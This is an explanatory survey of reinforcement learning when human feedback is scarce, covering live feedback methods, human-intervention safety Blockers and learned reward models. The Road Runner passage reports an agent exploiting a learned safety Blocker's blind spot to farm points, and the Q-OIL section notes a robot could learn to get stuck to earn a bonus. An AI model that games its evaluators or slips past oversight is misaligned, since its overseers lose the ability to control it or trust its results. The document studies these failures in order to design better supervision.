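# Reinforcement learning when people cannot give feedback during every episode

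## Reinforcement learning and the places where human judgement enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by attempting it repeatedly. After each attempt, or each step of an attempt, the program receives a score for how well it did, and it adjusts its behaviour to score higher on later attempts. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to improve the answers of language models.

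The method often needs thousands of attempts, and sometimes millions. When a computer can calculate the rating, as with the score of a video game, the main constraint is computing time. Many tasks have no such score. Only a person can judge whether a summary is fair or a room is properly clean, and a person can watch only a small fraction of the attempts a program needs to learn.

### The basic terms, with a robot that clears a table

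In *STEAM*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to clear a dinner table with seven objects on it. The robot has to throw away the disposable items, empty the containers of leftover food and stack them at the side. The researchers divide this job into 21 stages. Three cameras film the work at 20 frames a second.

The *agent* is the robot's control program. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, which here means the table, the dishes and the leftovers. At each time step the agent receives the current *state* (here, camera images and the positions of the two grippers) and chooses an *action* (where to move the grippers next). An *episode* is one attempt, which starts with a laid table and ends when the table is cleared or the attempt fails. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, and a *segment* or clip is a short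 stretch of it. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's internal numbers, written θ.

The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest average return. Liu and colleagues analyse their method with almost the simplest possible reward, −1 for every step until the task is finished, so an episode's undiscounted return is minus the number of steps it took.

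The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. With a reward of −1 per step, the value is minus the expected number of steps remaining. The *advantage* measures how much better a piece of behaviour turned out than the policy's average. For a segment, without discounting, it is the sum of the rewards in the segment, plus the value of the state at its end, minus the value of the state at its start. Suppose the robot needs 1,000 more steps on average from its current state, and 100 steps later it needs 850. The segment took 100 steps and shortened the remaining work by 150, so its advantage is −100 + 150 = 50. If the robot instead spills a bowl during those 100 steps and then needs 1,040 more, the advantage is −100 − 40 = −140.

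A large family of methods, the policy-gradient methods, turns advantages into learning with one line:

θ ← θ + α · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the change to the network that would make action a more likely in state s. The update moves the network in that direction if the advantage A is positive, and in the opposite direction if A is negative. How far it moves depends on the size of A and on a small constant α, the learning rate. The advantage shows only whether the action the robot tried did better or worse than usual, not which action was right.

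The method needs so many episodes mainly because a single attempt gives a noisy estimate of the advantage (a cup may topple by bad luck), so each update has to be small. In some methods, old trajectories also go out of date once the policy has changed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), on-policy methods train only on recent experience and are usually more stable, while off-policy methods reuse stored experience and so need less of it. Liu and colleagues avoided most of the practice by using recordings. They estimated an advantage for each frame and trained the policy to favour the actions in the better frames.

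### How people supply their judgement

The update works with any source of reward, good or bad. For the dinner table somebody has to decide what counts as clear, how much a broken plate matters, and whether a fast and careless job beats a slow and tidy one. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people grasp such tasks through broad concepts like safety or enjoyment, which are very hard to write down as a formula for an agent that lacks them. People can instead express their judgement through what they do, and five forms are common:

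- A score rates one piece of behaviour by itself, such as a mark out of ten for an episode or "good" and "bad" for single actions. The person has nothing to hold it against, and so has trouble keeping to the same scale from one clip to the next.
- A comparison states which of two clips is better. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find this easier than rating, though each answer carries little information. It gives no hint of which moment in the clip decided the matter.
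- A demonstration is a performance of the task by a person. Liu and colleagues collected 203 for the table, with an operator moving a pair of arms whose motion the robot's arms copied. A demonstration is rich in detail, but it needs someone who can do the task, and a policy that only copies will struggle to do better than its teacher.
- An intervention is the act of stopping the agent or taking control from it during an episode.
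- A correction is the better behaviour that the person then supplies. The table-clearing data include 42 episodes in which an operator took over and rescued the task.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human intervention reliably indicates that the robot's last action was wrong. In the study, 8 people supervised a simulated robot through 24 training runs. The robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but the takeovers followed stretches without progress. The corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations, by the estimates of a well-trained reference policy. This was a small pilot study, but it gives reason to treat corrections as hints rather than as examples to copy.

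The forms differ in when the person has to be present. *Live feedback* is praise, criticism, correction or intervention that reaches the agent while the episode is still running. Interventions must be live, but people can give scores and comparisons later from recordings. They can then replay the doubtful parts and judge only a few clips, such as ten out of ten thousand. However, they can no longer prevent a mistake, such as dropping a bowl, and the policy may have changed since the recording.

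Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why a person cannot simply take the place of the reward function. Giving rewards is too much work, even at one per episode. Learning has to pause until the person responds. And people struggle to score single actions consistently. Krueger and colleagues add that keeping a person on call costs money in itself, and that some agents act too fast for a human to reward them in time.

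### Three meanings of "long"

Researchers call a task long when an episode has many steps or takes a lot of clock time, or when the agent needs many episodes. The best table-clearing policy of Liu and colleagues successfully cleared the table 37.5 times an hour. That averages one success every 96 seconds, or about every 1,900 frames at 20 frames a second.

| Quantity | The table-clearing robot | What becomes harder as it grows |
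|---|---|---|
| Steps in an episode | roughly 1,900 at most | Credit assignment: working out which earlier action caused the result |
| Clock time of an episode | about a minute and a half | Watching even one episode to the end |
| Number of episodes | 339 recorded for training | Judging every episode |

These quantities need not rise together. Training a simulated robot may take a million episodes, each computed in a fraction of a second. In a clinical trial, one of the examples Krueger and colleagues use, the agent may make a single choice per patient and then wait months for the outcome. The table-clearing episode is short enough for anyone to watch, but watching 10,000 of them at a minute and a half each would take 250 hours. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Faster simulation, for example, produces more episodes per hour, so more of them go unjudged.

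### Distribution shift

People make their judgements in particular situations, and the agent later meets different ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then does damage with them in an office. Models often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations without showing any sign of uncertainty, so nobody thinks to check them.

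In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour also causes the shift. A robot that copies demonstrations makes a small error, which leaves the dishes in an arrangement that no demonstration covered, and there it makes a larger error. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite a known result that the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the episode's length under pure copying, while feedback during practice can keep the growth linear. An episode ten times as long may bring a hundred times the loss with copying, but ten times the loss with feedback. Live feedback is appealing partly because the person responds to the states the agent actually reaches.

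The same shift affects models that rate behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained their advantage model on expert demonstrations, then applied it to the robot's own, clumsier attempts. On a towel-folding task, the policy that learned from one model succeeded 72.7% of the time. When they trained three models and used the lowest rating for each frame, success rose to 92.3%. They attribute the improvement to the three ratings being similar on familiar frames and different on unfamiliar ones, so that using the lowest removes ratings that are too high. The percentages match 8 successes out of 11 and 12 out of 13, so the comparison may rest on few trials.

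### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In May 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the shortage of human judgement as a problem in its own right in his essay "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning". The setting is ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent sees its reward on only some episodes, even though its performance counts on all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, took up the idea and distinguished two versions. In one, chance decides which episodes show the agent its reward. In the other, called active, the agent asks for the rewards it would find most useful.

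When nobody is there to give feedback, the reward is hidden from the agent, which is different from a reward of zero. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) formalise this distinction in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with a "monitor" that either passes on the true reward or returns a blank. When a human supervisor goes home, the agent starts receiving blanks, but the task and what the supervisor would reward stay the same. Some rewards may stay hidden however long the agent explores, for instance if nobody ever supervises the evening shift, and then no algorithm can guarantee the best policy. The paper's agent assumes the worst about any reward it can never observe, which is safe but means it may pass over the best option.

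The crudest approach, discarding every episode without a reward, leaves almost nothing to learn from when people have judged only five episodes out of 10,000. The agent can use the other 9,995 to learn how the environment behaves, for example how far a pushed plate slides. Krueger and colleagues point out that this knowledge requires no human judgement. The agent can also use these episodes to learn from signals that are easier to obtain than the real reward but correlate with it. A cleaning robot whose true reward is a person's detailed inspection might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result fairly well, and that a check for visible dirt, which is easier still, does too. Such signals help only as long as they continue to predict the result of the inspection.

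The name has become less common. Kaufmann and colleagues now count the setting as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the missing rewards typically come from a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements.

Christiano also suggested comparing methods by the score N + 1000F, where N is the total number of episodes, F is the number on which the agent receives feedback, and lower scores are better. An agent that practises for 10,000 episodes and gets feedback on 5 scores 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000. With feedback on every episode, it would score 10,010,000, about 667 times as much. Feedback on one more episode improves the score only if it saves more than 1,000 episodes of practice. In the first example, feedback on ten more episodes would add 10,000 to the score, so it would not be worthwhile even if it made nearly all the practice unnecessary.

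Krueger and colleagues instead deduct an amount from the agent's reward each time it asks for a judgement, and the agent tries to maximise the total that remains. For a repeated choice among fixed options, they argue that the best plan is to ask for a run of observations and then stop for good, because the agent has less and less time left to use what it learns. In the worst case, the loss over n rounds grows as n^(2/3) with the deduction and n^(1/2) without it. Ignoring constants, that is about 460 against 100 for 10,000 rounds. The stopping rule relies on the options never changing, so an agent under distribution shift may have to start asking again.

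The weight of 1,000 in Christiano's formula is a convention, and the real ratio varies widely. An episode of table clearing occupies an expensive machine for a minute and a half, and someone has to reset the table afterwards, while judging the recording takes about as long as watching it. In a fast simulator, an episode costs almost nothing, and an expert's careful judgement may cost far more than 1,000 episodes. If the weights are left open, the total cost is N times the cost of a trial plus F times the cost of a judgement. The cost of a trial includes machine time, wear, computing and any damage the agent does while it learns. The cost of a judgement includes the person's time and expertise, and the expense of keeping them available for when the agent needs an answer.

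## Live human feedback and why it runs out

The simplest way to give an agent human judgement is to have a person watch it and react. The person needs no programming skill and no formula for the reward, and can stop once the behaviour looks right. Between 2009 and 2017 researchers built several such systems, and some learned useful behaviour within minutes. The systems interpret the person's reactions differently, which affects what the agent can do after the person leaves.

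### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent gets no other reward. From the key presses it learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. At every time step the agent does the following:

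1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the last step. Call the sum h.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the signal that Ĥ predicted for its last action, and adjusts Ĥ to shrink the difference.
3. It looks at the new state, computes Ĥ for each available action, and takes the action with the highest value.

The agent ignores silence because a trainer who presses nothing may be looking away, or may have left satisfied.

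TAMER also chooses the action it predicts the trainer will approve of most right now, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of future rewards. This works because the trainer considers later consequences when giving feedback. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can foresee the trouble it will cause and disapproves at once. An attentive trainer therefore does most of the credit assignment, and the agent only has to fit a function to labelled examples.

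Some of the credit problem remains, because people react late. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate a single action. TAMER therefore divides each signal among the recent steps. If f is the probability distribution of the trainer's delay, and a step began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the step's share is

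cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The distribution is zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster. For Mountain Car, the researchers treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the key press comes just as a step ends, that step, which covers the last 0.15 seconds, gets no credit. The step before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each.

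Nine people trained Tetris agents using TAMER, which learns from live human feedback, and the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. A method that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Some methods did far better with enough games, including a genetic algorithm that reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, about 8,900 times TAMER's score. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further.

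In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people outperformed a conventional learner during the first five episodes and performed about as well as it did after that. The conventional learner had been tuned for its results over 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

A later version, Deep TAMER, replaced the simple prediction function with a deep neural network so the agent could learn from screen images. With 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people.

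### COACH: feedback as an advantage

TAMER works best if a trainer gives the same action the same score every time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

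The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and some saw a "good" dog that took the best route. In the third episode every dog took the detour. The workers rated its first step as follows:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
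|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a dog behave badly tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to criticise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. This suggests that people rate an action against the behaviour they have come to expect.

The advantage measures the same thing: how much better an action is than the policy's average. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which puts the trainer's feedback f in the place of the advantage in the policy-gradient update:

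θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

If the feedback is zero, the policy does not change. This suits the way people train, because they can stop praising the right action once the agent takes it reliably. By then the action is no better than the agent's average, so its advantage is near zero. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Real trainers can only estimate the advantage, because they must guess the agent's policy from what they see it do.

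The researchers then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, while a trainer sent signals of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH credited each signal to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or travelling back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took under two minutes to train.

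With TAMER, the same robot learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught it to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added into one large signal. Later, the trainer gave a single reward for staying still. Because this reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, TAMER lowered its prediction, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. The comparison is informal, though, since one of COACH's inventors did all the training.

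### What happens when the trainer goes home

Suppose a trainer spends the day teaching a robot to clear a table and leaves at 6 p.m. The robot keeps practising until 8 a.m., and a machine lays the table again after each attempt. At 90 seconds per attempt, the robot makes about 560 attempts while the trainer is away.

After its trainer leaves, a TAMER robot can keep using its prediction function Ĥ to choose actions all night. But the human feedback h is zero at every step, so neither Ĥ nor the policy changes, and the robot's performance stays the same.

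The robot could do more with a different algorithm that treated Ĥ as a reward and searched for behaviour with a high predicted total. MacGlashan and colleagues mention later work on TAMER along these lines, which needed a model of the environment for planning. The predictions may also go out of date, because ratings in the virtual-dog study depended on what the trainer had come to expect, and Ĥ reflects what this trainer expected of the robot during the day.

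When the trainer is absent, a COACH robot's feedback signal f is zero, so every update is zero. The robot stores no prediction of the trainer's judgement, so it can't keep learning alone. The silence does no harm, because the policy stays the same whether the trainer is absent or satisfied.

A third design uses the person's signal as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Pilarski and colleagues did this in 2011 to train the controller of a prosthetic arm. If a robot trained this way to stack plates kept learning overnight, it would treat the missing feedback as a reward of zero. Stacking plates would then bring less reward than before, and the robot would begin to unlearn it. Its designers would have to switch off learning whenever the trainer left.

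All three robots generate information all night about how dishes slide and topple, but the basic algorithms do not use it to improve the policy.

### The argument against live feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this limitation into an objection to COACH and to the work of Pilarski and colleagues. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

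1. Some tasks need a huge number of trials. An agent that learns an Atari game from scratch may need thousands of hours of play.
2. People judge slowly. Somebody has to see the behaviour before reacting to it.
3. The method learns only during episodes in which a trainer gives feedback.
4. Somebody would therefore have to sit through thousands of hours of play, so the task is out of reach.

Two thousand hours is 50 working weeks of 40 hours, for one agent learning one game. A simulator can normally run a game much faster than real time, but it has to slow down so a person can follow the action. People's attention is also limited. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they are tired or satisfied with the agent's progress.

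Christiano and colleagues discuss TAMER separately. It learns to predict the trainer's signal, so its predictions could in principle replace the trainer, but researchers had tried it only on much simpler tasks that an agent can learn fairly quickly. Christiano's team extended the idea by training a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, so researchers have to make at least one of them false to avoid it. They have tried this with each premise by training a substitute for the person, cutting the number of trials, and looking for ways to learn more from each human signal.

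### A substitute for the supervisor in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent can keep learning under a person's rules after the person has left. They were concerned about safety because a reinforcement learner usually learns that an action is disastrous by trying it, which is unacceptable if the action is hitting a pedestrian. Their scheme, HIRL (Human Intervention RL), puts a person between the agent and the environment.

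A person sees each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The computer records each state and action, and whether the person blocked the action. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate these decisions and takes over the supervision permanently. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so the researchers set the Blocker to intervene even when its confidence was fairly low.

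Two of the authors acted as supervisors. They watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down to let them react. The Blocker then supervised for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Since Atari games contain no real catastrophes, the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as one:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|
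| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes, and the agent mastered the game |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes, and the agent played well |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000 |

Without supervision, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never supervised, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

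The researchers also tried having a person block catastrophes only at first, after which the agent received a large penalty for causing one. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent, but never stopped causing them completely. The Pong agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Someone or something therefore has to supervise such an agent for as long as it keeps learning.

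#### The failure in Road Runner

The Road Runner result comes from the second version of the Blocker. With the first version, the death rate stayed very low early in training, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

The cause was a loophole in the scoring. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked different from others in the game, and the Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger. This is an early example of an agent exploiting the errors of a learned evaluator during training.

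The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. Deaths fell by a factor of 20. But the repair depended on someone noticing the failure, which appeared long after the human supervisors had stopped watching.

### How much human time supervision takes

Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time their scheme needs:

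C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophe. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

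Once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the calculation would have been:

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

That is 110 days without a break, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to teach a network one simple rule about a paddle. The human would spend most of this time watching the agent do nothing wrong. A more competent agent therefore takes longer to supervise this way, because the Blocker still needs examples of mistakes and the agent rarely makes any.

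Faster judgements would help only a little. The researchers take 0.1 seconds per judgement as the lower limit for a person, and at that speed the person would still have to watch continuously for two weeks. They estimate that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. A person would need at least a year to watch them all.

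There is more room to reduce the other two factors. The researchers suggest lowering ρ with agents that look for catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower N. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, provided a detector always calls them back when a new danger appears.

The experiments covered only catastrophes that a supervisor can prevent at the last moment, but a car on ice may need to brake long before a crash looks imminent. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to such cases. Its system uses a learned model of the environment to predict several steps ahead, and four Blockers check the predicted states for catastrophes. If they find one, the system replaces the action in advance. In five simulated control tasks, it had fewer catastrophes than HIRL and the other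 methods tested. A person or an explicit rule must still define what counts as a catastrophe.

In all of these experiments, the environment kept supplying a reward after the supervisor left. The Atari agents received their score throughout, and the Blocker only had to identify forbidden actions. A Blocker alone would not teach a robot to clear a table well, because avoiding broken plates is only part of the job.

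### Robots that need only hours of practice

The claim that learning takes thousands of hours applies to agents that start from nothing, and a robot that starts with some demonstrations can need far less practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches a real robot and takes over when it gets stuck or does something unsafe. The robot stores these corrections and learns from them along with its own attempts. On almost all of the paper's tasks, it reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, which is short enough for a person to easily stay throughout.

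Researchers still use live corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trained a robot arm on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. Training for each task began with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then corrected the robot with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in all directions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several recent systems that use live corrections to improve vision-language-action models, which are large networks, already trained on robot data, that turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

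Teegavarapu and colleagues tried this with a two-armed robot. After 25 demonstrations, they froze the pretrained model and trained a small second network to adjust its movements. One task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot completed this task in 50% of test episodes with their learning method, Q-OIL, and in none with a standard combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. The operator took control 17 times during training with Q-OIL and 36 times with the standard method.

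These results contradict the premise about the number of trials, at least for short tabletop tasks, but they depend on the test conditions. In experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues, where four people supervised simulated robots, HIL-SERL's learning method failed to learn two tasks within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. The robot started each episode from a random position, which makes a task harder. Live supervision is practical in this work partly because somebody has to be there anyway. In many of these experiments, a person puts the objects back after every episode.

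### How much a live correction is worth

People can give feedback slowly if the agent learns a lot from each signal. The TurtleBot made about 3,600 decisions in two minutes, and the trainer reacted to only some of them. COACH and TAMER both apply each signal to several actions. The agent can learn even more from a correction, because it shows the robot a different way to act.

The quality of people's corrections limits how useful live feedback can be. In the intervention study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person, according to the reference policy's estimates. Even for the participant with the highest rate, the robot's own action was at least as good in about 30% of corrections.

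Another measure divides the number of steps to the goal after a given action by the number after the best action. The result averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in.

These figures may understate what people can do. The participants controlled the simulated arm through an interface that could move the gripper but not rotate it, and the reference policy may undervalue sound strategies that differ from its own.

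Q-OIL uses corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for steps that the person controlled, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions. A simple version of this bonus would also raise the value of the states just before the person took over, where the robot was in trouble, because a state's value includes expected future rewards. The robot could then learn to get stuck to get the bonus.

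To prevent this, Q-OIL learns two sets of value estimates. The first includes only the reward for the task. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of later rewards from the first, so the bonus cannot spread back to earlier steps. As the robot improves and the person takes over less often, the bonus matters less.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL raised success rates by 10 to 50% over the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised those runs, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary between supervisors. Better use of corrections reduces the work, but the supervisor still has to watch the robot to know when to step in.

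### Replacing the operator with a recorded demonstration

In July 2026, another group tried to remove the operator from this kind of training altogether. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that operators get tired and react at inconsistent speeds. They studied when people intervened in HIL-SERL and wrote rules to do the same job. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one recorded demonstration and follows three rules:

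- If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back. It does so only if this takes the robot forwards along the path, so that it does not undo progress.
- If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening. Without this rule, the robot's performance on a drawer-opening task peaked and then got worse.

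The researchers tested AutoSERL on six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. The robot learned to succeed in all 50 test episodes of every task, with the interventions switched off. HIL-SERL matched this result, starting from 20 demonstrations and with a person intervening. AutoSERL took 35 minutes to learn to hang the spoon, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. It was slower only for the USB plug, at 8 minutes compared with 6. In a plug-insertion task, the robot needed 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

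In these tests, the objects started in the same place every time. When the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, AutoSERL still did better than the same learning method without interventions, but they tried this on only one task. A single demonstration also contains little information about how to recover from unusual mistakes. The researchers say this limits the method on tasks that can go wrong in many ways. For example, no single recording could show a table-clearing robot all the ways a cup can tip, roll or spill.

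AutoSERL also still needs some human judgement. Nobody has to steer the robot any more, but a person labels each attempt by hand, with a reward of one for success and zero otherwise. Labelling is quick for a USB plug task that trains in eight minutes. For a task with thousands of hours of attempts, labelling every outcome would bring back the problem that Christiano and colleagues described.

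## Learned reward models

After a person has judged a few hundred clips, a neural network can learn to predict how they would judge other clips. A *reward model* is a network trained to do this. It takes in a piece of behaviour and returns a number, which is higher for behaviour that people would probably like more. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this number as its reward.

A table-clearing robot with a reward model could keep learning after its trainer left at 6 p.m. The model would score each of the roughly 560 overnight attempts, and the robot would adjust its policy after each one. The number of trials can therefore grow without more human judgements. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, because both supply the learning signal. But the reward model's scores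 are predictions, and they may be wrong for behaviour unlike anything people have judged.

### How a reward model differs from similar functions

Other functions in reinforcement learning also turn behaviour into a number. Suppose the robot is reaching for a bowl of leftovers:

- TAMER's predictor Ĥ already reflects the trainer's view of what the reach will lead to, so the agent simply takes the action with the highest prediction. With a reward model, the agent adds up the predicted rewards over time and has to learn for itself which early actions lead to a high total.
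- A value function includes the rewards still to come, so a reach that earns almost nothing in itself can lead to a state with a high value. The value also depends on the policy, since a clumsy robot can expect less from the same state. What people want from the robot need not change as its skill improves.
- A hand-written reward is a formula that somebody has typed in. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives one that makes a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height, the effort in its joints and its backward movement. The researchers spent two hours writing it.

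### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy together. Their system runs three processes:

1. The agent practises. At each step, the reward model computes a reward r̂(o, a) from the agent's observation o and action a, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the recordings and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell.
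3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The processes are asynchronous, so they run at the same time without waiting for each other. The agent keeps practising while the person thinks or takes a break.

Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time was roughly proportional to length. People took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison.

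People were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. This matters because the two clips usually start from different states. A clip that starts from a winning position has a high value, but the reward model should learn only how good the events in the clip are.

### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model has to produce a number for every step, while the person gives one answer about two whole clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests, connects them. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in each clip, then

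P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose that in clip 1 the robot scrapes leftovers into the bin, and the predicted rewards add up to 2. In clip 2 it stacks a bowl that still has food in it, and they add up to 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

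exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The researchers rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before the agent used them.

The reward model learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the answers:

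loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are one half. The system leaves out pairs that people could not compare.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would favour each clip, so the corrected probability is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71. For the two table-clearing clips, the loss depends on the answer as follows:

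| The person's answer | Loss with the plain formula | Loss with the 10% correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |

If the person prefers clip 2, the plain loss is about four times as high as if they prefer clip 1. Training then raises the predicted rewards in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the clip the person did not choose, which is 0.73 here and would have been 0.27 if the person had preferred clip 1.

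The correction has a larger effect when the model is very confident. If the sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the clip with the lower sum a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen. If a person then chooses that clip by pressing the wrong key, the loss is 10 with the plain formula and about 3 with the correction, so a single mistake distorts the model less.

Each comparison applies to whole clips rather than particular moments, so the first update changes the rewards throughout both clips. Over hundreds of comparisons, the network can learn what the preferred clips have in common, such as food going into the bin.

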